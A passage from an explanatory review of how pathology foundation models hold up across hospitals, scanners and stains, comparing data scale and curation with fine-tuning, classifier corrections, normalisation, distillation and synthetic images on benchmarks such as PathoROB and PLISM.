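Midnight-12k may have another advantage, since it was trained on slides from TCGA, one of PathoROB's three sources. Without TCGA, its average is 0.71, compared with 0.73 for UNI2-h, which is still very good for a model trained on 12,000 slides. Grisi and colleagues examined the overlap using a larger set of oesophagus tiles, some of them from TCGA. Every model separated biology from hospital better on the TCGA tiles, even DINOv2-B, which had not been trained on them. Midnight-12k improved much more than any other model, but it still ranked first without the TCGA tiles. They conclude that the overlap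 increases Midnight-12k's lead, but that it would lead without it.

Midnight-12k's robustness varies across datasets, however. On Camelyon, its index was 0.478, well below Virchow2's 0.80. A hospital whose slides look more like Camelyon's than TCGA's might therefore benefit little from the model's high average.

### How HERO limits common tissue

HERO is a more direct attempt to choose the training data. Its average index was 0.892 with 575,000 slides, while Virchow2 scored 0.861 with more than five times as many. On the line through the six older models, an archive the size of HERO's would give an index of 0.74, and matching HERO's score would take about 2.7 million slides.

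The slides came from one laboratory, which used three types of scanner, and they yielded 1.126 billion tiles. Some kinds of tissue were heavily over-represented. Specimens from the female genital tract made up 7% of the slides but 27% of the tiles, because the pieces of tissue were large. Lung specimens made up 18% of the slides but only 10% of the tiles. Training on randomly chosen tiles would therefore have used much of the computing on a few common patterns. Li and colleagues corrected this imbalance in three steps, without using diagnoses.

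1. **Embed.** A fixed DINOv2 network turned each tile into a list of 768 numbers.
2. **Cluster.** A program sorted 48 million sample tiles into 100,000 groups with similar numbers. It then assigned every tile in the archive to one of these groups and merged the groups into 10,000 larger clusters.
3. **Cap.** The researchers kept every tile from small clusters but limited the number from large ones. They set the limit so that exactly 500 million tiles remained.

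If cluster c contains n tiles and the limit is L, the number kept is

q = min(n, L)

For example, suppose an archive has four clusters with 10, 40, 200 and 750 tiles, and the developer wants 450 tiles in total. A limit of 200 tiles per cluster keeps 10, 40, 200 and 200. The largest cluster's share falls from 75% to 44%, while the smallest cluster's share rises from 1% to 2.2%. The method makes rare patterns more frequent in training, but it can't create examples that the archive lacks.

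The clusters reflect how tiles look, so they may depend on staining as well as tissue. When Grisi and colleagues tested a similar DINOv2 network on Camelyon, it encoded the hospital about as clearly as the presence of a tumour, with accuracies of 91% and 92%. Limiting the largest clusters may therefore also have reduced the share of the most common stains and scanners. Li and colleagues suggest that this gave less common acquisition conditions more exposure, which could be why curation improved robustness.

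HERO's developers didn't test the effect of curation separately. HERO also differs from the older models in its archive, network and training method, and the developers caution that their comparison doesn't isolate these effects. They didn't train a version on randomly chosen tiles because of the computing it would have required. Training the same network on 500 million random tiles from the same archive would be the decisive test. Until someone does this, HERO shows that 575,000 slides can be enough for a high index, but not that limiting common tissue was the reason.

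They did test one part of the training method, a loss added in a short final stage to keep the relationships between parts of a tile close to those in an earlier version of the network. This raised the index from 0.881 to 0.892. HERO was therefore already ahead of Virchow2 before this stage, and most of its distance above the line must come from something else.

HERO's lead also depends on which models are compared. Li and colleagues didn't include GenBio-PathFM, which scored 0.886 with about 177,000 slides in tests by Filiot and colleagues. The difference of 0.006 between HERO and GenBio-PathFM is too small to mean much, and GenBio-PathFM did better on Camelyon. Filiot and colleagues later raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 by fine-tuning them.

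### Atlas 2 and 5.5 million slides

Before any such fine-tuning, the model pretrained on the most slides has the highest index. *Atlas 2* (Alber, Milbich and colleagues, 2026) describes this model, which has 2 billion parameters and was pretrained on 5.5 million slides from two German university hospitals and the Mayo Clinic. Its index was 0.940 on Camelyon, 0.879 on TCGA and 0.964 on Tolkach ESCA, an average of 0.928.

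Atlas 2 is serious evidence in favour of scale, because neither HERO nor Midnight-12k matches its robustness. Those two models show that an archive of a given size can produce very different results, but a developer who wants the most robust model available may still need both a very large archive and a good training method. However, Atlas 2 scores only 0.036 higher than HERO with almost ten times as many slides, whereas the line through the six older models predicts a gain of 0.22 for a tenfold increase.

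Atlas 2 doesn't isolate the effect of data volume either. The previous version of Atlas averaged 0.850. For Atlas 2, the developers expanded the archive, enlarged the network and improved the training method at the same time. The slides also cover many diseases, stains, scanners and magnifications, so expanding the archive also made it more varied.

Atlas 2-S, a 22-million-parameter version trained to imitate the full model, averaged 0.869, slightly higher than Virchow2, which is nearly 30 times its size. As with H0-mini, a small model can retain much of a large one's robustness. A hospital with limited computing may therefore benefit from 5.5 million slides without collecting them or running a 2-billion-parameter model.

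The developers of Atlas 2, HERO and Midnight-12k all tested their own models. Atlas 2 has the closest connection to the PathoROB benchmark, because most of its developers work at Aignostics, which helped to create PathoROB, and the two papers share several authors. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and PathoROB's code and data are public, but a team that knows a benchmark well can design a model with it in mind. The scores for Midnight-12k are better supported because Grisi and colleagues, Filiot and colleagues and the Atlas 2 team all measured similar values. Grisi had also helped to develop one of the 20 models in his comparison, Prost40M, which came near the bottom.

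### Other tests of the same models

PathoROB compares different pieces of tissue from different hospitals. A second benchmark, PLISM, uses the same piece of tissue and changes only the scanner or the stain, so any difference between two embeddings must come from how the image was made. One of its measures is whether a tile's match is among the ten tiles most similar to it after such a change.

Scores followed slide count less consistently on this test. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, Virchow2 had an overall score of 0.464, slightly below H-Optimus-0's 0.480, although it trained on six times as many slides. UNI2-h trained on a much larger archive than the older UNI but scored only 0.332 to UNI's 0.325. HERO had the highest score, 0.607. Changing the stain hurt every model more than changing the scanner. HERO ranked the matching tile in its top ten 42% of the time after a change of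 stain and 79% of the time after a change of scanner.

In tests by Alber and colleagues, the small Atlas 2-S scored 0.677 on PLISM and the full Atlas 2 scored 0.645. The full model scored higher on PathoROB, so the model least affected by a change of stain isn't necessarily the best at recognising the same disease at another hospital.

HERO did well on both benchmarks, but adversarial attacks lowered its classification score by 44.5%, the second-largest loss among eight models after H-Optimus-1's 57.4%. Virchow2 lost 31.1%. Li and colleagues argue that such attacks don't resemble the differences between scanners or laboratories. The result agrees with the experiments on photographs, in which robustness to natural shift and robustness to attacks were largely unrelated.

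Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) make the strongest claim against scale in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*. They gave 17 models a tile and two alternatives, one with the same kind of tissue from another slide or hospital, and one with a different kind of tissue from the same slide or hospital. A robust model should rate the first as more similar to the original tile. Guessing would be right half the time.

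On three datasets that compared different slides, Virchow2 was right 46%, 71% and 23% of the time, while a Midnight model trained on at most 92,000 slides was right 46%, 72% and 20% of the time. Scores below 50% mean that both models often chose the wrong tissue from the same slide. Zhang and colleagues conclude that scaling the training data doesn't solve this problem, which they attribute to the way pathology models learn.

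General-purpose language models that can interpret images did better on average. GPT-5 Nano, for example, was right 57%, 64% and 46% of the time. DINOv2, which had no pathology pretraining, also beat Virchow2 on two of the three datasets. This fits DINOv2's surprisingly high robustness index and supports the view that models often learn too much about how slides were made when they are pretrained on pathology data.

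The comparison with language models is uneven, however. The researchers told the language models to focus on cells and tissue structure and ignore differences in staining, whereas the pathology models received only the images. Language models have also trained on enormous amounts of other data, so their advantage doesn't show that data volume is unimportant. The similar scores of Midnight and Virchow2 are better evidence that adding pathology slides isn't enough by itself, though the two models also differ in size and training method.

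## 2024 to 2026: correcting medical models with small, targeted data

Correcting an existing pathology model may take far less data than pretraining one on a million slides, which few research groups can do. In July 2026, Filiot and colleagues reported fine-tuning ten pathology models to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. The robustness index rose for all ten, from an average of 0.72 to 0.87. The table shows eight of them.

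| Model | Pretraining slides | Original index | Index after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 58,000 | 0.469 | 0.806 |
| Phikon | 6,000 | 0.476 | 0.630 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.622 | 0.885 |
| UNI2-h | over 350,000 | 0.757 | 0.908 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.759 | 0.924 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 500,000 | 0.811 | 0.917 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.858 | 0.918 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 177,000 | 0.886 | 0.918 |

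About 70% of the average gain came from the Camelyon lymph-node slides, where Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.019 to 0.702. The slides came from five Dutch hospitals, and the fine-tuning used no data from any of them. The researchers sorted Phikon-v2's embeddings of these slides into clusters and scored how well the clusters matched the hospitals and the presence of tumour, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Fine-tuning lowered the hospital score from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised the tumour score from 0.00 to 0.67.

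The models generally became more accurate as well. On 63 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations and survival, every model's average score rose, and the average across all ten went from 54.9 to 56.6. There were small losses elsewhere, such as H0-mini doing slightly worse on a set of tile-level tests. Adversarial attacks also did less damage to every model, and Virchow2's classification score fell by 7.7% under attack instead of 31.1%. This is surprising because the two kinds of robustness had little to do with each other in photographs.

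In the earlier comparison of six pathology models, a tenfold increase in slides went with an index 0.22 higher. At that rate, the average gain from fine-tuning is worth four to five times as many slides, and Phikon-v2's gain of 0.337 is worth

10^(0.337/0.22) ≈ 34 times as many,

or about two million slides. This is only a rough yardstick. The slope describes six models that differ in many ways, so it doesn't predict what more slides would do for any one of them. The index also can't exceed 1, which leaves GenBio-PathFM much less room to improve than Phikon-v2.

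Filiot and colleagues don't establish how little data the correction needs. They call the fine-tuning lightweight and label-free, and they released the corrected versions of Phikon-v2 and Midnight-12k. But *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that, as of September, their paper had no method section and didn't specify the training data, the loss or which parameters they trained. Other researchers can test the released models but can't repeat the procedure.

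### An open method that trains on 50 slides

The same critique introduces SPECTRA, a similar method with published code. It uses the PLISM dataset, whose 91 slides show the same 46 types of human tissue under every combination of 13 stains and seven scanners. Software has aligned the slides, so each one includes the same 16,278 locations. SPECTRA trains on 50 of the slides and holds back the other 41, each of which was made with a scanner or stain that isn't in the training set.

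Each training step works as follows:

1. The program picks two combinations of scanner and stain, and 900 tissue locations, which gives 1,800 tiles.
2. For each tile, it compares the model's embedding with those of the 900 tiles from the other combination.
3. It adjusts the model to bring the embedding of the matching location closer and push the other 899 away.

All 900 candidates share a scanner and a stain, so the model can't use image style to find the right match and has to rely on the tissue itself. SPECTRA uses LoRA and trains parameters equal to less than 5% of the network.

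The method raised the index of all seven models tested. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.470 to 0.836, and the other six ended between 0.888 and 0.909. The best versions came after 100 to 200 steps, or at most 360,000 tile presentations, while Virchow2's pretraining used about 2 billion tiles. All the slides came from the same set of tissue samples, so they added almost no new biology, but they gave the model direct examples of the differences it should ignore.

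These scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers used the robustness index to decide when to stop training. But the models also improved on the 41 held-out slides. After a change of scanner, they picked the matching tile from 256 candidates more than 99% of the time, up from 75–98%. After a change of stain, the rate rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. This test used new scanners and stains but the same tissue as the training set. Several models' confidence estimates also became less accurate.

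Paired slides may not be essential. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small adapter using strong augmentation and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the resulting embeddings. They conclude only that the adapter may make the embeddings more robust.

### Correcting the classifier

A developer can also leave the foundation model alone and correct the smaller slide classifier that makes the diagnosis. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, did this for eight foundation models and two bowel cancer tasks. They added two losses to the classifier's ordinary training. The first pulls together the embeddings of the same piece of tissue from two scanners and pushes apart those of different patients. The second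 penalises any difference between the classifier's final scores for two scans of the same slide.

The first task was to predict whether a patient would have a good or poor outcome. The researchers trained classifiers on slides from 1,138 patients, with each slide scanned on two machines, and used another 5,501 scans to choose settings. They then tested the classifiers on about 2,900 patients from a different trial. Each patient had one slide scanned on five machines and a second slide that another laboratory had prepared.

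With ordinary training, the classifiers gave the same prediction for two images from the same patient 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the foundation model, so the scanner could change a patient's predicted outcome. With the added losses, agreement exceeded 93% for six of the eight models. In the second task, predicting whether an early cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, agreement for the classifier built on Virchow2 rose from 80% to 97%, and its AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

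Most of the gain in agreement came from the loss on the final scores. Making the embeddings alike had a smaller and less reliable effect, perhaps because later layers can amplify the remaining scanner differences. Giving the added losses too much weight reduced accuracy, and the best weight ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the model and task. A hospital would need a separate tuning set to find the right weight.

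The main drawback is having to scan each training slide twice, but the trained classifier needs only one scan per slide. Henriksen and colleagues acknowledge that scanning twice may be impractical. They expect that artificially altered copies could replace the second scan, though probably with a smaller benefit.

### Stain normalisation and batch correction

Stain normalisation, an older and simpler remedy, recolours every image to match a reference slide, so it needs almost no extra data. But recolouring can leave traces of the original stain and can also remove useful information.

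Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, compared three colour normalisers with random colour changes during training, using 1,224 public microscope images of mouth tissue. They recoloured the images to simulate five laboratories, trained networks on four of the laboratories and tested them on the fifth. Training with random colour changes gave an average AUC of 0.894, higher than the Reinhard (0.883), Macenko (0.865) and Vahadane (0.827) normalisers.

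One reason is that colour is partly a sign of disease. A classifier given only colour statistics had an AUC of 0.725. Cancerous tissue tends to take up more of the blue-purple dye, and recolouring every image to one standard hides some of that difference.

Normalisation can also fail to remove a shortcut. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training images. When the link was complete, several foundation models had an AUC near zero even after Reinhard normalisation. They ranked almost every pair of positive and negative images in the wrong order, as a classifier would if it relied on the hospital's colours and the test images reversed the link. Macenko normalisation worked better here, although it had done worse than Reinhard's on the mouth images.

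Batch correction works on embeddings instead of images. In its simplest form, a program subtracts each hospital's average embedding from that hospital's data, so that all hospitals have the same average. This can remove disease signal when hospitals have different disease rates. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for a tumour and 0 for normal tissue. Hospital A's tiles are 90% tumour and hospital B's are 10%, so their averages are 0.9 and 0.1. After the subtraction, a tumour from A scores 0.1 and normal tissue from B scores −0.1. The difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.2 because the subtraction removed most of the disease signal as if it were a hospital effect.

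Filiot and colleagues argue that correcting a model's finished embeddings can reduce the scanner effect but can't remove it entirely. In H-Optimus-0, changing the scanner seemed to move all the embeddings by roughly the same amount in the same direction, which subtraction could undo. But when the task was to find the same tissue on another scanner, the fine-tuned version matched the original's performance about eight layers earlier in the network. Its final score was also higher, at about 0.99 out of 1 compared with 0.91. This evidence is indirect, but it fits Henriksen and colleagues' review of earlier work, which describes the gains from stain normalisation and batch correction as generally limited.

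### Distillation into a smaller model

Distillation can improve robustness without paired slides. In *Distilling foundation models for robust and efficient models in digital pathology* (2025), Filiot, Dop and colleagues trained H0-mini to imitate H-Optimus-0, which has about 13 times as many parameters. At each step, the two networks received differently altered copies of the same tile, and training adjusted H0-mini to match H-Optimus-0's output. The 43 million tiles came from 6,093 TCGA slides.

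The researchers then used PLISM to test whether each model placed a tile's match among its ten most similar tiles. After a change of scanner, the small model, H0-mini, did so for a median of 86% of tiles, compared with 74% for its teacher, H-Optimus-0. After a change of stain, the two were about equal, at 32% and 33%. Their average robustness indexes were also almost the same, at 0.814 for H0-mini and 0.811 for H-Optimus-0.

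Some of the improvement carried over to diagnosis. The researchers built classifiers to predict inherited BRCA mutations in breast cancer patients and compared their predictions across different scans and stains of the same tumours. At one French centre, H0-mini scored 0.92 and H-Optimus-0 scored 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. The gap between the two models was usually much smaller for predictions of hormone receptor status.

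Distillation still requires a fair amount of compute. This run used 4,350 hours of GPU time, and distilling a model of this size takes about 1.7 times as long as training it from scratch. Distillation also requires a good teacher. Phikon, which was trained on the same slides without a teacher, found the match only 13% of the time when the scanner changed.

### A few slides from other hospitals

Hospitals that can't obtain paired scans may be able to use some ordinary slides from other hospitals instead. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish 14 types of soft-tissue tumour, including several rare cancers. The first training set had 835 slides stained at one London hospital. The second had the same slides plus 121 from a collection stained at many hospitals. The main test used another 813 slides from that collection.

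All seven models did worse on slides from many hospitals than on slides from the London hospital. Adding the 121 slides significantly improved four of them: UNI2-h, CONCH 1.5, Google's Path Foundation and ResNet50, an older network without pathology pretraining. Virchow, TITAN and PRISM showed no significant change. Virchow and TITAN were already the most accurate on outside slides, so they had less to gain.

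The extra slides increased the training set by only 14%, so volume alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. But the slides also came from new cases, and the researchers didn't test the effect of adding 121 more slides from the London hospital instead. Three of the improved models became slightly less accurate on London slides, which suggests a hospital should check a model's accuracy on its own patients after such a change.

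### Few-shot adaptation of an image-and-text model

In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), Imam, Marew and Yaqub applied the same idea to BioMedCLIP, a model that covers many kinds of medical image and was trained on 15 million captioned figures from medical articles. They used LoRA to fine-tune it on 1% to 10% of the training images for five tasks: blood cells, breast scans, chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and cross-sectional scans of the retina. The fine-tuning images were clean, and the test images had corruptions such as noise, blur and pixelation.

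With 10% of the images, the new model, RobustMedCLIP, made fewer errors than BioMedCLIP on eight of ten corrupted test sets. The exceptions were one set of breast images and one of retinal photographs. On the two chest X-ray sets, BioMedCLIP's error was 98% and 115% of the general-purpose CLIP model's, while RobustMedCLIP's was 78% and 61%. On both sets of retinal photographs, RobustMedCLIP made about a third more errors than general-purpose CLIP.

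Much of the gain came from learning the tasks rather than from resisting corruption. On one set of blood-cell images, BioMedCLIP was about 9% accurate on clean images and 8% on corrupted ones, so it barely worked even without corruption. The reported error ratios imply that RobustMedCLIP was about 80% accurate on clean images and 43% on corrupted ones. It is far more useful on corrupted images, but it also loses much more accuracy when images are corrupted.

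Imam and colleagues varied the share of training images they used. Going from 1% to 10% of the images clearly reduced errors on chest X-rays and cross-sectional retinal scans but made little difference on retinal photographs. They suggest that variety across types of image matters more than volume, but they didn't test this because they didn't vary the number of image types.

### A better starting model or a better objective

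Hua and Zhou used their simulated laboratories to separate the effects of pretraining and correction on a model's robustness. Their correction, SICA, gives the network two differently recoloured copies of each image and penalises differences between its outputs. It also mixes the image styles of different training examples and aligns the embeddings of each class across laboratories. In the table, the pretrained network is fixed and only the classifier on top of it changes. The two pretrained networks are about the same size.

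| Pretrained network | Classifier | AUC at the unseen laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary photographs | Simple | 0.854 |
| Phikon | Simple | 0.879 |
| Phikon | Larger, trained on recoloured copies | 0.923 |
| Phikon | The same, with SICA | 0.934 |

Pathology pretraining added 0.025. A larger classifier and recoloured copies together added 0.044, though the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The explicit objective added another 0.011, which wasn't statistically significant. Most of the improvement over Phikon with a simple classifier therefore came from the larger classifier and recoloured copies, which required no new images or special objective.

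Cleaning the data helped about as much as SICA did. Hua and Zhou found 28 images that were exact duplicates filed under both "cancer" and "normal". After they removed these and other redundant copies, and kept near-duplicates in the same simulated laboratory, the AUC of an ordinary network rose from 0.894 to 0.909. SICA had raised it to 0.906 on the uncleaned data. Some of the gain from cleaning came from removing test images that no model could have classified consistently, rather than from improving the model.

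None of this carried over to patients at other institutions. On images of 150 such patients, an ordinary network had an AUC of 0.580 and the network trained with SICA had 0.502, which is no better than guessing. Hua and Zhou attribute this mainly to magnification, because the new images showed the tissue at about twice the scale of the most magnified training images. Pretraining didn't help Phikon with magnification either. When the researchers trained it on one magnification and tested it on another, its AUC was 0.573, compared with 0.672 for the network pretrained on ordinary photographs. A small correction can make a model robust to the kind of variation it targets without making it robust to other kinds.

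### Synthetic medical images

A generative model can supply examples of patients or hospitals that are rare in the training data. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on real medical images, using each image's diagnosis as an input where one was available. In some experiments, they also used the hospital or the patient's sex as an input. They then generated equal numbers of images for each hospital or sex, kept the original mix of diseases, and trained classifiers on the real and synthetic images together.

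On lymph-node tissue, synthetic images with random colour changes raised accuracy at an unseen hospital by 48.5% relative to a classifier trained without either. The gain over a classifier trained with colour changes alone was only 3.2%, so the colour changes, which take much less computation, provided most of the benefit. Synthetic images helped more when labels were scarce. With only 100 labelled images from each of two hospitals, they reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst of the three training hospitals.

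For chest X-rays, the researchers trained both the generator and the classifier on CheXpert and tested the classifier on the NIH collection. The average AUC for five conditions rose by 5.2%, and the gap in AUC between men and women shrank by 44.6%. The generator had received no NIH images, so this is a fair test of how the classifier would perform at a new hospital.

The largest gains were on skin images. In one experiment, the labelled training set had at most 100 images from the less common sex. With synthetic images, the classifier caught 27.3% more of the high-risk conditions in patients like those in the training set and 63.5% more in Australian patients. But the model that generated these images had trained on unlabelled Australian images, so the Australian clinics weren't entirely new to the system.

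These methods reduce the need for labels more than the need for images. The pathology generator was trained on about 300,000 labelled tiles and 1.8 million unlabelled ones, and the X-ray generator on about 200,000 images. A hospital with a few hundred images of a rare disease couldn't simply repeat the procedure. Zhou and colleagues later filled a chosen gap in their London data by adding synthetic eye photographs of people under 40, which also helped only on some tasks.

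A generator can also copy the gaps in its own training data. If that data includes very few older women with a condition, the generator may produce the same typical picture repeatedly, or pictures that don't show the condition correctly. A classifier trained on these images would make confident mistakes about the patients the images were meant to help. Ktena and colleagues therefore recommend using synthetic images only as a supplement to collecting real ones, and testing on real patients from outside the original hospitals.

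Gains for small groups also need checking at each new site. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that removing demographic shortcuts made models fairer on patients like those in their training data, but that this fairness didn't carry over to data that differed from the training data. This shows that fairness at one hospital is weak evidence of fairness at another. It doesn't contradict the results for synthetic images, because the study used different methods.

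### Does cheap correction depend on earlier scale?

Almost all of these methods start from a model that has already learned from a large dataset. A model can learn to ignore a scanner's effects from the 50 slides used by SPECTRA, but that is too few to learn what most cancers look like. Correction may therefore need little data only because someone else has already collected the large dataset.

The weakest models partly support this objection. Fine-tuning by Filiot and colleagues helped Phikon but couldn't make up for its poor start. Its index afterward was 0.630, still well below the 0.814 that H0-mini had reached with the help of a large teacher and no such fine-tuning. On Camelyon, the fine-tuned Phikon reached only 0.244.

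Phikon-v2 is better evidence that correction can replace some scale. Its corrected index of 0.806 is almost the same as the uncorrected index of H-Optimus-0, which was trained on more than eight times as many slides. In the bowel-cancer outcome task, Phikon-v2 and Hibou-L were the least consistent of the eight models both before and after correction. But after correction with the added losses, both varied less between scans of the same patient than any of the eight had before correction.

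The number of pathology slides is also a poor predictor of how well a corrected model will do. Virchow2 and GenBio-PathFM both ended at 0.918, although Virchow2 used about 17 times as many slides. Midnight-12k reached 0.924 with 12,000 slides, close to the 0.928 that Atlas 2 reached with 5.5 million slides and no such correction. But Midnight-12k still depended on a large dataset, because it started from DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million natural images. It also scored lower than Atlas 2 on Camelyon, at 0.907 compared with 0.940.

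The sarcoma study included ResNet50, a network with no pathology pretraining. It improved significantly with 121 slides from other hospitals, so this kind of correction doesn't require a foundation model. But when the researchers trained on only one to eight cases of each tumour, every foundation model did better than ResNet50, and most exceeded 80% accuracy with eight. Large-scale pretraining seems to matter most when a hospital has very few examples of the disease. Neither of the studies that fine-tuned pathology models on scanner and stain differences included a network without pathology pretraining, so it isn't known how little pretraining data that method needs.
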